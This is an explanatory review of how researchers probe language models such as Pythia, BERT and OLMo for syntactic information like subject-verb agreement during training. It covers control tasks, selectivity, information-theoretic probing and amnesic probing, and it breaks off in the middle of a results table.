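# Decodable and used syntactic information in language models during training

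## What does a probe curve show, and what would it mean for a model to use syntax?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next word of a text. Its makers give it no rules of grammar, yet after training it usually produces grammatical sentences. Computational linguists therefore ask what the network has learned about syntax, the rules by which words combine into sentences, and when in training it learned this. To study both questions, they often use a probe, a small classifier that takes numbers from inside the network and predicts a grammatical property, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. A probe curve plots the probe's accuracy on copies of the model saved at successive points in training, and it usually rises early.

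The rise in the probe curve may mark when the network starts to rely on the property to predict words. Or the property may only have become easy for an outside classifier to find, in which case the network could start relying on it later, or never. A probe alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, and doing so also requires being clear about what "relying on" means.

### From text to a prediction

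Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024) describes how they are trained. The model receives a stretch of text and predicts the next word. The training procedure compares the prediction with the word that actually follows and adjusts the network's internal parameters (its weights) so that the same context would produce a smaller error. At the start, the predictions are no better than chance. The model actually predicts tokens, which can be words or pieces of words, but the examples below use words that are single tokens.

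The computation inside the network matters for everything that follows, and Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set it out in full. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then updates the vector at every token position in two stages. Attention heads gather information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward network works on each position separately. Both add their result to the vector that is already there:

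new hidden state = old hidden state + attention output + feed-forward output

The running sum is called the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Pythia-1B, which recurs in this literature, has 16 layers and hidden states of 2,048 numbers. It computes 80 hidden states for the five words "the keys to the cabinet", one per word per layer.

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at the last position into a score for each word in the vocabulary. Its technical name is the unembedding matrix, or readout. As He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, write it, the score of a word v is the dot product h · w_v, where h is the hidden state and w_v is the row of the readout that belongs to v. A standard function (softmax) converts the scores into probabilities. The choice between "are" and "is" then depends on a single quantity:

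score(are) − score(is) = h · (w_are − w_is)

The last hidden state can contain information that doesn't affect the choice between "is" and "are". This is true of any component orthogonal to w_are − w_is, even if a classifier could easily detect it.

### Checkpoints and probes

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model's weights at one point in training, labelled by training step, the number of weight updates made so far. Commercial developers rarely publish checkpoints, so most of the evidence comes from a few open suites. The most heavily used is Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained 16 models of 70 million to 12 billion parameters on public data presented in the same order. They released 154 checkpoints of each model, at step 0, at each power of two from 1 to 512, and every 1,000 steps up to 143,000. One step covers about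 2.1 million tokens. The spacing of the checkpoints limits how precisely anyone can date a change during training. A Pythia model takes in about a billion tokens between steps 512 and 1,000, with no public checkpoint in that interval.

The Allen Institute for AI released a newer suite, *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), with models of 7 and 32 billion parameters, their training data and all intermediate checkpoints. Researchers have begun to use it to study how models develop during training. *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), for example, samples checkpoints from step 0 to step 1,413,814 of Olmo 3's first training stage.

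A linear probe for number is a short formula. In the version of Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, it is

p(singular | h) = σ(θ · h + b)

where h is the hidden state at one token position and one layer, θ is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. To fit it, a researcher runs many sentences of known number through the model, records h for each, and adjusts θ and b until the formula predicts the labels well. The model's own weights stay frozen throughout. Accuracy on sentences held back from the fitting is the result. For a probe curve the researcher normally fits a fresh θ and b at every checkpoint, so the direction θ may differ from one point on the curve to the next.

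A probe's accuracy means little without a baseline, such as the accuracy of the same probe on the untrained network or on a control task with random labels. Low accuracy can also result from how the feature is defined, even when the network encodes the information. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) describe a network trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, but they reached 99% when the labels were "my stone" and "your stone", relative to the player about to move. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a stated model, location in the model, definition of the feature and dataset. Each point on a probe curve is likewise specific to those four choices.

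### Why "the keys to the cabinet are" tests syntax

Subject-verb agreement in English means that a present-tense verb matches its subject in number, as in "the key is" and "the keys are". In much ordinary text, copying the number of the neighbouring noun gives the right verb form. But in "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the noun next to the verb is the singular "cabinet", so a system that makes the verb agree with the most recent noun will produce "is". Linguists call a noun like "cabinet" an attractor, meaning that it stands between the subject and the verb and has the opposite number from the subject. To get such sentences right in general, a system has to identify the head noun of the subject, which depends on the structure of the sentence.

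Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg (2016), in *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies*, made this into a standard test for neural networks. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a sentence word by word, to predict whether the coming verb would be singular or plural in sentences from Wikipedia. For comparison, they trained another LSTM on only the common nouns of each sentence, in order, without the words that signal structure. The nouns-only network erred on 4.2% of sentences, so a model can score above 95% on natural text with very little syntax. This is why the test needs attractors. When the last noun before the verb was an attractor, the nouns-only network erred in 46.4% of cases, while the network that saw all the words erred in about 6%.

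These networks were explicitly trained on number, whereas an LSTM trained only to predict the next word did worse than chance on the harder sentences. Transformers later did better, and Millière reports that even the small transformer BERT performed almost perfectly on the same task, with no noticeable loss when several attractors intervened. There is therefore little doubt now that trained transformers can succeed on this test, but it is harder to determine how they succeed and from what point in training.

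Agreement is well suited to studying whether a model uses syntactic information because the property has two values, is easy to label, and should determine the form of one output word. But agreement is only one construction, and most of the tests are in English.

### Decodable, expressed and used

Three different facts about a checkpoint tend to go under the name of "knowing" subject number.

Grammatical number is *decodable* if a specified probe can predict it from the hidden states better than specified baselines can. He et al. call this "available".

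Number is *expressed* if the model's own output, without an outside classifier, gives the correct verb form a higher score than the wrong one. Measured accuracy depends on the scoring rule. He and colleagues score each sentence separately, so guessing gives 50%. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, use pairs such as "the key to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinet", and count a pair as correct only if the model gets both right. At steps 256 and 512, their Pythia models always favoured the singular verb, whatever the subject. On a balanced set, such a model scores 50% when sentences are scored separately and zero when they are scored in pairs.

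A model *uses* number if changing the number information inside it causes its output to change in the expected direction. Pushing the hidden state from "plural" to "singular" should shift the predicted verb from "are" towards "is", and an edit of the same size in a random direction should not.

Each of these measures has an onset, the first checkpoint at which it passes a stated threshold and stays above it. A model thus has onsets of decodability, expression and use, and a probe curve shows only the onset of decodability.

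A model also always uses information for a particular output and at a particular place. It might use subject number to choose between "it" and "they" in a later sentence but ignore it when choosing the verb form. Place matters because the information moves. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) edited BERT's hidden states so that they carried the opposite number. In sentences where only the subject noun showed the number, editing the subject's position in the early layers (0 to 6) made nearly all the verbs wrong, while the same kind of edit in layers 10 to 12 had no effect. An edit at the verb's position in layer 12, along directions fitted to that position, cut accuracy to 7.6%. In *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages*, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) describe a similar route in a model that predicts the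 next word. Number matters at the subject in early layers, and attention in layer 13 then carries it to the last position, where the model makes its prediction.

A probe can miss the movement of number information from a noun towards its verb. Lasri and colleagues found that a noun's grammatical number was almost fully decodable at the noun's own position in every layer of BERT, although the information moved towards the verb between the third and eighth layers. A high probe score at the noun in a late layer is therefore weak evidence that later computation still depends on the number encoded there. Hao and Linzen point out that a model may use a feature even if editing its representation does not change the model's behaviour, because the edit may have missed the relevant encoding.

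### An invented example with three checkpoints

A toy model illustrates how syntactic information can become decodable and become used at different points in training. Suppose its last hidden state has two coordinates, h₁ and h₂. The test set contains equal numbers of "the key to the cabinet", "the key to the cabinets", "the keys to the cabinet" and "the keys to the cabinets". h₂ always records the number of the nearest noun, "cabinet" or "cabinets", as +1 for plural and −1 for singular. Because the test set is balanced, h₂ carries no information about the subject's number.

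At checkpoint A, the first coordinate, h₁, is +1 or −1 at random, and score(are) − score(is) equals 2h₂. At checkpoint B, h₁ is +1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but the score difference is still 2h₂. At checkpoint C, the hidden states are the same as at B, but the score difference is now 2h₁. Flipping the first coordinate means replacing h₁ with −h₁ and leaving everything else unchanged.

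| Checkpoint | First coordinate | Output depends on | Probe accuracy | Verb accuracy | Verb accuracy after flipping h₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | random | h₂ | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| B | subject number | h₂ | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| C | subject number | h₁ | 100% | 100% | 0% |

For "the keys to the cabinet", the hidden state at B is (+1, −1). A probe decodes "plural" from the first coordinate, h₁, without error, but the score difference is −2 and the model produces "is". Flipping h₁ gives (−1, −1) and leaves the difference at −2. At C the difference is +2, which puts the odds at about 7 to 1 in favour of "are", and flipping h₁ reverses them. The probe curve jumps at B and stays flat from B to C, although the model begins using h₁ to choose the verb only at C.

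In this example expression and use start together, but with small changes to the example, one can occur without the other. Suppose that a third coordinate at C also holds subject number, and that the output depends only on this copy. The probe on h₁ and the model's choice of verb are both still 100% accurate, but flipping h₁ does not change the output. Perfect decoding and perfect behaviour together would therefore not show that the model uses the encoding the probe found.

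A model can also use number information before that use changes which verb it produces. Suppose the score difference is 0.5h₁ − 2, a strong lean towards the singular like the one Yao and colleagues observed. The difference is −1.5 for plural subjects and −2.5 for singular ones, so the model always produces "is". Flipping h₁ still shifts the difference by one point in the direction that number predicts. Measuring scores therefore reveals use that counting changed verbs would miss, so the onset of use depends on the output measure as well as on the model.

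Trained networks can come close to checkpoint B. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on strings of nested brackets, where the structure is known exactly. In their base model, nesting depth was strongly decodable by step 5,000 of 500,000. On harder versions of the task, removing the decoded depth directions from the residual stream did not reduce the trained models' accuracy, whereas blocking attention from each closing bracket to its partner reduced it by about 97 percentage points. Other edits, made inside the attention mechanism, suggested that the same directions help steer attention. The finding that the directions were not used therefore applies only to removing them from the residual stream, and these networks were very small.

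### The disputed inference

Researchers have distinguished between finding information and showing its use almost since probing began. In *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) trained "diagnostic classifiers" to predict grammatical number from the internal states of an LSTM. In the network's upper layer, the classifiers were right about 90% of the time on sentences where the LSTM went on to favour the correct verb, and about 62% of the time where it favoured the wrong one. The researchers went beyond this correlation between decoding and behaviour by using the classifiers to adjust the states. Agreement improved, and they concluded that the classifiers pick up features the network actually uses.

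*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a survey of the method, explains why a probe's accuracy alone cannot show that a model uses a property. The probe is trained separately from the model, and the model's own task plays no part once the hidden states have been extracted. The result is therefore a correlation between the hidden states and the property. Belinkov contrasts the work of Giulianelli and colleagues with a later study by Elazar and colleagues, who removed decodable properties from a model's states and found that removing a property with high probe accuracy did not necessarily make word prediction much worse.

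Researchers agree that a well-controlled probe shows that information is decodable, but they disagree about how far this supports the claim that the model uses it. Recent work gives little support to the hope, held by some, that linear probes would find mainly what the network relies on because they are simple. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) treats it as settled that decodability does not imply reliance. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) questions whether a probe's direction, as well as its accuracy, is good evidence of what the model uses. On a probe for true and false statements, features chosen using their activation statistics flipped the model's behaviour nearly three times as often as those that best matched the probe's weights.

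As Lasri and colleagues argue, a model can use a property only if that property is extractable from its states. So if a probe can find the encoding that the model will come to rely on, in the place where the model will rely on it, use cannot begin before the property becomes decodable. The probe curve does not show how long after that point use begins.

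## How much of a rising curve is due to the probe, the words or the untrained network?

Most published probe curves for grammar rise steeply near the start of training and then flatten. In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT that learns by filling in masked words, and saved 62 checkpoints over a million steps. At each checkpoint they fitted linear classifiers for linguistic tasks such as part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on). Averaged over these tasks, 97% of the improvement came within the first 200,000 steps. On most tests of facts and common sense, the model took more than half of the run to reach 97% of its best score. They also checked, without a probe, whether the model gave correct sentences higher scores than incorrect ones. For subject-verb agreement, this preference developed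 at least as fast as the classifiers' accuracy.

In *Subspace Chronicles*, Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023) probed published checkpoints of BERT from five training runs of 2 million steps, each with different random starting weights. Probes on the earliest trained checkpoint, at step 20,000, already scored close to their final results on many tasks, so the researchers repeated the early part of training and saved 29 more checkpoints. Scores rose steeply between steps 1,000 and 10,000. Part-of-speech tagging passed 90% of its final score in that period, while labelling the grammatical relations between words took until about step 100,000.

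Ten thousand steps are only 0.5% of the run, and Müller-Eberstein and colleagues conclude that the models acquire syntactic knowledge rapidly. But their part-of-speech probe already scored above 60% at step 0, when the network's weights were still random. (The score is F1, which accounts for both missed and false labels.) An untrained network has no knowledge of grammar, so this score must come from the probe's own training, the words in the test sentences, and the ability of even a random network to pass those words on. The same three factors can contribute to every later point on the part-of-speech curve.

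### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe is trained on labelled examples, so it may learn the task instead of finding the answer in the hidden states. For example, a probe can learn that the vector for "walk" goes with the label "verb" without any information about the word's role in the sentence (*Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages*, 2025). *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a method for measuring how much a probe can achieve this way.

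1. List every word type, meaning every distinct word, in the corpus.
2. Draw a random tag for each word type from the same 45 tags as in the real task, with roughly the same frequencies. "Walk" might become a preposition.
3. Relabel the corpus, giving each occurrence of a word its random tag regardless of context.
4. Train the same kind of probe on the same hidden states with the random tags, and test it on new sentences.
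5. Subtract: selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

The random tags are unrelated to grammar, so the probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag, and it has to guess for words that were not in its training data. Hewitt and Liang built a second control for dependency edges, where the real task is to find the word that a given word depends on. For this control, they randomly assigned each word type one of three rules: attach the word to itself, to the first word of the sentence, or to the last.

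They ran both controls on the first layer of ELMo, an LSTM language model. In the table, the bilinear probe is the equivalent of a linear probe for pairs of words, and a multilayer probe is a small neural network with one or two hidden layers of 1,000 units.

| Task | Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Part of speech | one hidden layer | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
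| Part of speech | two hidden layers | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Dependency edges | bilinear | 89.0 | 82.4 | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges | one hidden layer | 92.3 | 93.0 | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges | two hidden layers | 93.9 | 92.0 | 1.9 |

The three part-of-speech probes have nearly the same accuracy on the real task. But the multilayer probes could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so their 97.3% is much weaker evidence about ELMo than the linear probe's score. Even the linear probe got 71% of arbitrary tags right. On dependency edges, the probe with one hidden layer did slightly better on the random rules than on the real grammar. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its control accuracy on part of speech to 80.6% and lowered its accuracy on the real task by only 0.1 points. Dropout, the most popular way of restraining such probes, did little for selectivity.

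Selectivity accounts only for the shortcut built into the control task, in this case memorising a label for each word. A recent review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is therefore somewhat too strong in saying that high selectivity indicates that a representation genuinely encodes the property. Other data may allow other shortcuts. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. Success depends partly on how early in the reasoning the state occurs, so the control assigns random labels to positions instead of words. A probe for subject number would likewise need a control for anything else in the test sentences that correlates with number.

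### The objection that a weak probe underestimates the model

Hewitt and Liang's advice favours probes that are bad at memorising. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argue for the opposite choice. If the aim is to find out how much information the hidden states contain about a property, then the quantity to estimate is the mutual information

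I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

where T is the property, R is the hidden state, H(T) is the uncertainty about the property in bits, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains once the hidden state is known. No probe can reveal the remaining uncertainty exactly. A probe's average error in bits (its cross-entropy) is always at least as large as H(T | R), so every probe gives a lower bound on the information, and a more accurate probe gives a tighter one. On this view a deliberately weak probe just gives a worse estimate. Pimentel and colleagues also object to treating memorisation as cheating, since a speaker of a language has to memorise its words.

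FastText assigns one fixed vector to each word whatever its context, so it can serve as a baseline for BERT. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits. The best probe reduced this to 0.23 bits using BERT's hidden states and to 0.39 bits using fastText vectors. BERT did better than fastText in only five of the eleven languages tested. The gap was wider for dependency relations in English, where 0.45 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 1.00 with fastText. A part-of-speech curve is therefore poor evidence about syntax, because the words alone remove most of the uncertainty about part of speech.

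Pimentel and colleagues point out that their argument implies BERT's hidden states contain exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence itself. This is because BERT computes the states from the sentence by a fixed procedure, and different sentences almost certainly produce different states. The same reasoning applies to a network with random weights, so a perfect probe's curve would be flat from step 0. Liu and colleagues came close to this result in a pilot study. On an untrained RoBERTa, their multilayer classifiers scored far above the linear ones, and in some cases almost as high as at any later checkpoint.

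Liu and colleagues reply that a probe curve should show how easily the information can be extracted, because this is what training changes. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is a reasonable target, but complain that nobody had defined it rigorously. Liu and colleagues' reply seems right for the question of when a model starts to use syntax, because information that only a powerful outside network can recover doesn't help the model unless its own later layers can recover it too. The model's readout is linear, so a linear probe on the last hidden state extracts information in the same way. The match is looser in earlier layers, because the layers after them are nonlinear and may recover information that a linear probe misses.

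One attempt to put a number on ease of extraction is Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). They replace accuracy with a codelength, the number of bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who has only the hidden states. In the version that Müller-Eberstein and colleagues use, it is

codelength = bits for the labels, given the probe's predictions + bits for the probe itself

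A probe that memorises thousands of word-tag pairs may predict the labels well, but it takes many bits to describe. A short code requires a simple probe that also predicts well.

### Selectivity along a training run

Applying a control task to a probe curve means training two probes at every checkpoint, one on the real labels and one on the random ones. An invented example shows why both are needed. The task is to label words as nouns or verbs, which are equally common. In the test set, 80% of the tokens are words that are always nouns or always verbs, and the other 20% are words like "love" that are nouns half the time and verbs half the time. A probe that only recognises words gets 90% of the recognised tokens right (all of the unambiguous ones and half of the ambiguous ones) and guesses the rest with 50% accuracy. On the control task, it gets every recognised token right.

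Suppose training only makes words easier to recognise. The probe recognises 20% of the tokens at step 0, 60% at step 1,000 and all of them at step 10,000.

| Step, network 1 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 60% | −2 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 80% | −6 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 100% | −10 |

In a second network, the probe never identifies more than 20% of the words, but the hidden states of all nouns come to share a component that verbs' hidden states lack.

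| Step, network 2 | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58% | 60% | −2 |
| 1,000 | 74% | 60% | 14 |
| 10,000 | 90% | 60% | 30 |

The two networks have identical ordinary probe curves. Only the control shows that the first has become better at distinguishing individual words, while the second has come to represent a grammatical category.

Real runs will mix the two, which makes selectivity harder to interpret. It can stay flat while a category is forming if words become easier to recognise at the same rate, and it can rise with no gain on the real task if word identity becomes harder to read. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a probe that works by prompting the model scored 74.48% on the part-of-speech control, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task, although the paper's other experiments suggested it was the most selective of the probes compared.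 The paper questions the assumption that control accuracy comes from the probe alone. Control accuracy also depends on the hidden states, which change from one checkpoint to the next, so a published curve should show the real and control accuracy separately as well as the difference.

### The untrained network as a baseline

The step-0 baseline is the score of the same probe on the untrained network. It is often high because random weights preserve much of the information in the input. Each word starts with a random vector that is the same every time the word appears, so a probe can still recognise the word and memorise its usual label. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues give this explanation for the 60% at the start of their part-of-speech curve. Random attention heads also mix some information from neighbouring words into each position, which gives the probe a little context.

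Subtracting the step-0 score from every later score can understate what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo with an untrained LSTM that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input. A linear probe for part of speech scored 96.3% on the untrained network and 96.6% on ELMo's second layer. Taken alone, the difference of 0.3 points suggests that the second layer had learned nothing about part of speech. But selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained network and 31.4 for ELMo's second layer, which means the probe relied much more on recognising words when applied to the untrained network. A step-0 score therefore shows what a probe can achieve without any learning in the network, but not how much of a later score the probe achieves in the same way.

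Codelength avoids some of these problems. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues report it at each checkpoint as a percentage of its value at step 0, so the comparison with the untrained network is built in. By this measure, part-of-speech information kept getting easier to extract well after step 10,000, when the ordinary score had levelled off.

### The words in the prompts

A words-only baseline is a simple classifier trained on counts of the words in each prompt, without a language model, and the probe has to beat it. For agreement, the baseline's accuracy depends heavily on how the prompts are built. For example, a probe might use the hidden state at the last word of prompts such as "the keys near the cabinet" to predict whether the subject is singular or plural. If "key" appears only as the subject and "cabinet" only as the other noun, a classifier that checks for the word "keys" is always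 right.

Using every noun in both roles removes this shortcut. "Keys" and "cabinet" then occur together both in "the keys near the cabinet", which has a plural subject, and in "the cabinet near the keys", which has a singular one. A classifier that ignores word order can only guess between these two, but it is always right when both nouns have the same number, so it scores 75% on a balanced set. A probe accuracy of 75% on these prompts would therefore not be evidence of syntax, even though random guessing gives 50%. If only the prompts with attractors are counted, the words-only baseline drops to 50%.

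Baselines of this kind can change how we interpret the order in which properties become decodable. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) ran four linear probes on OLMo-2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000. One distinguished sentences with a morally loaded word from neutral ones ("She betrayed the woman", "She greeted the woman"). Another classified an act by its context, such as a lie told to protect someone or to humiliate them. The other two distinguished positive from negative sentiment and grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. A property's onset is the first checkpoint at which the probe's accuracy, averaged over the layers, reached 70%.

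| Property | Words-only classifier | Onset of the probe | Probe accuracy at step 36,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded word | 86% | step 1,000 | 96.0% |
| Sentiment | 80% | step 2,000 | 97.6% |
| Moral content from context | 63% | step 5,000 | 76.9% |
| Grammaticality | 59% | step 6,000 | 77.4% |

The order of the onsets exactly matches the words-only baselines. The more a property depends on single words, the earlier its curve rises. The order therefore doesn't show that syntax is learned last, and Reblitz-Richardson doesn't base the argument on it. The low ceiling for grammaticality may also be due to the method, because the probes use an average of the hidden states over the whole sentence, which discards much of the information about word order.

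Another safeguard is to keep the nouns in the test prompts out of the probe's training data. If "keys" occurs in both, the probe can memorize its number. A strict split excludes "key" and "keys" together, and in both roles. In an untrained network, what the probe has learned about "keys" doesn't help it classify the unrelated random vector of "dogs", so accuracy should fall to 50%. (An exception is a model that splits nouns into a stem and a separate token for the plural ending, because different nouns would share that token.) This split also serves the same purpose as a control task. A probe cannot predict the random label of a noun that is missing from its training data, so control accuracy is at chance by construction.

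Reblitz-Richardson used a similar test for moral content that depends on context, training a probe on three types of sentence and testing it on a fourth that shared almost none of the decisive words. On the fully trained model, the probe scored 84.8%, against 59.8% for a words-only classifier. This gap is much better evidence that the information goes beyond vocabulary than any onset would be.

A probe's success on new nouns is still not enough to show that it has found syntactic information. After some training, the vectors of plural nouns probably share some feature, so a probe at the noun's own position can generalise from "keys" to "dogs" without any information about sentence structure. A stronger test combines new nouns with attractors and probes the hidden state at the position where the model predicts the verb.

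### A probe that learns to parse

The probes so far train a small classifier and leave the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning trains the model itself on the labelled task. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights, a network that started from random weights matched the part-of-speech score of the model that had completed pretraining (the ordinary training on predicting words), so it had learned to tag from the tagging data alone. But for dependency relations, longer pretraining helped up to the last step.

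Matsuda and Asahara (2026), in *Probing the Dynamics of Syntactic Ability Acquisition Throughout LLM Pretraining*, chose something in between. They used LoRA, a method that keeps a model's original weights fixed and trains small additional matrices inside its layers. They fitted new matrices for each of 33 languages at 24 stages in the training of OLMo-2 7B. To even out the amount of training across languages, they repeated small collections of parsed text (nine times for Greek) and used only part of the largest, so that each language supplied roughly 300,000 to 600,000 words, counting repeats. The model then wrote out its analysis of each sentence as a table, with each word's part of speech, the word it depends on and the type of relation. Within the first 1,000 to 2,000 steps of pretraining, its tables covered over 90% of the words in every language. The final model correctly identified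 both the word depended on and the type of relation for 92.4% of English words.

There is still a considerable risk that Matsuda and Asahara's probe creates the ability it measures, although they present their method as a light intervention that reduces this risk. Their LoRA matrices have 20 million trainable parameters, whereas a linear probe for grammatical number on Pythia-1B has 2,049. The matrices also change the network's computations, so the hidden states are no longer those of the original checkpoint. And the model has to learn part of the task while the probe is trained because, as the researchers explain, it doesn't learn the definitions of the grammatical labels during pretraining.

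The results for other languages show how hard it is to separate these contributions. The filter for OLMo-2's main corpus kept only documents that it rated at least 99% likely to be English, yet the model scored 92.8% in French, 92.1% in Czech and 91.5% in Japanese. What the model learned from English may carry over to other languages, or the corpus of 3.9 trillion tokens may have contained enough non-English text despite the filter. The LoRA matrices may also have learned much of the grammar from the parsed sentences. Running the same procedure on the untrained network, or with random labels, would help to distinguish these explanations, but the main results include neither control.

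The probe's training data can also shape the curves. Indirect objects and clauses that serve as subjects appeared late and unstably in most languages. The English training set contains only 649 indirect objects and 293 such clauses among more than 200,000 words. Matsuda and Asahara attribute the pattern partly to this scarcity, but they say it doesn't fully explain the Czech and Greek results.

The curves still show that later checkpoints are easier to turn into parsers. The matrices have the same size at every checkpoint, and the training on parsed text is the same for a given language, so the rise must reflect a change in the model. It doesn't establish that the hidden states of later checkpoints already contain the parse, still less that the models use it to predict words.

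### When accuracy stops rising

Once a probe's accuracy reaches its ceiling, it can't show further change in the representation. Reblitz-Richardson's probe for morally loaded words rose from 58.6% accuracy at step 0 to 94.2% at step 4,000, and was still at 95.3% at step 36,000. To see whether anything changed between those last two steps, Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on clean hidden states, then added increasing amounts of random noise to the test states until accuracy dropped below 60%. The noise level at that point is called the critical noise, and a representation with a low critical noise is fragile.

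This measures how far hidden states lie from the flat boundary that a linear probe draws between classes. If a correctly classified state lies at distance d from the boundary, noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate pushes it across with probability Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At a distance of 2, that probability is about 2% for σ = 1 and 31% for σ = 4. If every state lay at this distance, accuracy would fall to 60% at σ ≈ 7.9. If the states lay further away, it would take more noise to reduce accuracy to 60%, even though accuracy without noise would still be 100%.

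But the distance also depends on the units. Multiplying all hidden states by two doubles d, and so doubles the critical noise, without making the property any clearer. In raw units, the average critical noise fell from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000, while accuracy stayed flat. After Reblitz-Richardson rescaled the hidden states of each layer to a standard size, the critical noise rose only slightly, from 13.8 to 15.0, so most of the apparent change was due to scale.

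Fragility did differ between three copies of one checkpoint that were trained further on different texts. Probe accuracy was 74% or 75% for all three, but the copy trained on repeated statements such as "Stealing is wrong" was more fragile than those trained on fables or on Darwin. After correcting for scale, the gap was about a third as large and only just distinguishable from zero. So fragility can reveal differences when accuracy has saturated, though they may be smaller than they appear in the raw numbers, and this evidence concerns moral content. The closest parallel for syntax is the part-of-speech codelength, which kept improving after the ordinary score had flattened.

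These controls make it safer to claim that a property is decodable at a checkpoint, but they cannot show that the model uses it, because none of them involves the model's output. A network like checkpoint B in the earlier invented example could pass them all and still choose between "is" and "are" based on the nearest noun. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues describe their study as correlational for this reason, and recommend targeted interventions for finding out how a model learns a particular task.

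## What happens when the decoded information is removed?

One way to test whether a model uses the information a probe can decode is to remove that information and see whether the model's output gets worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) developed a procedure for this in *Amnesic Probing* and applied it to BERT. They train a linear probe for a property, remove the information the probe relies on from the hidden states, and run the rest of the model on the edited states. If the model uses the property, it should predict words less accurately.

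### Removing one direction, then many

A linear probe computes θ · h + b, so it responds only to the part of h that lies along θ. Let u be θ scaled to length 1. Subtracting the part of h along u gives

h′ = h − (u · h) u

For h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8), the calculation is

u · h = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2

(u · h) u = (1.2, 1.6)

h′ = (2, 1) − (1.2, 1.6) = (0.8, −0.6)

The dot product of u with h′ is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the probe's score is just the constant b. The same is true of every other edited state, so the probe gives the same answer for all of them. The vectors whose dot product with u is zero form the probe's null space, and the edit projects each state onto it.

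A single projection is seldom enough, because several directions may each carry part of the information. In the example, all the edited states lie on the line through (0.8, −0.6). If plural subjects tend to fall towards one end of that line, a new probe can still separate them from singular ones. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, therefore repeat the step, in a method called iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

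1. Train a linear probe on the hidden states.
2. Project all the states onto its null space.
3. Train a new probe on the projected states, and project again.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Combine the projections into one matrix.

Amnesic probing multiplies the hidden states by this matrix as the model runs. INLP guarantees only that linear probes will fail. When Ravfogel and colleagues removed gender from word vectors in 35 rounds, the accuracy of a linear classifier fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered gender 85.0% of the time.

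The method can also remove much of the hidden state. Each round deletes one direction for a property with two values and up to 41 for a property with 41 labels, and BERT's hidden states have only 768 dimensions.

### Two controls

Deleting hundreds of directions could harm a model regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also delete the same number of random directions and compare the damage. If deleting random directions does as much harm, the experiment provides no evidence that the model used the decoded property.

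In the other control, the researchers restore the removed label by attaching 32 numbers that represent it to each edited state, and then retrain the model's output layer. If accuracy doesn't return, the edit must have destroyed more than the property. If accuracy does return, that is only weak evidence that the edit removed nothing else, because the retrained layer may be using the label to make up for other losses, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. Adding the label raised accuracy by 3 to 4 points even in unedited BERT.

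### Results for BERT

In the main experiment, BERT receives the whole sentence and reproduces each word from its last hidden state. Without edits, it gets 94% of the words right. The table gives its percentage accuracy after each edit. A dependency label is a word's grammatical relation to the word it depends on, and phrase start and end mark where phrases begin and finish.

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Random removal | Property removed | Label given back |
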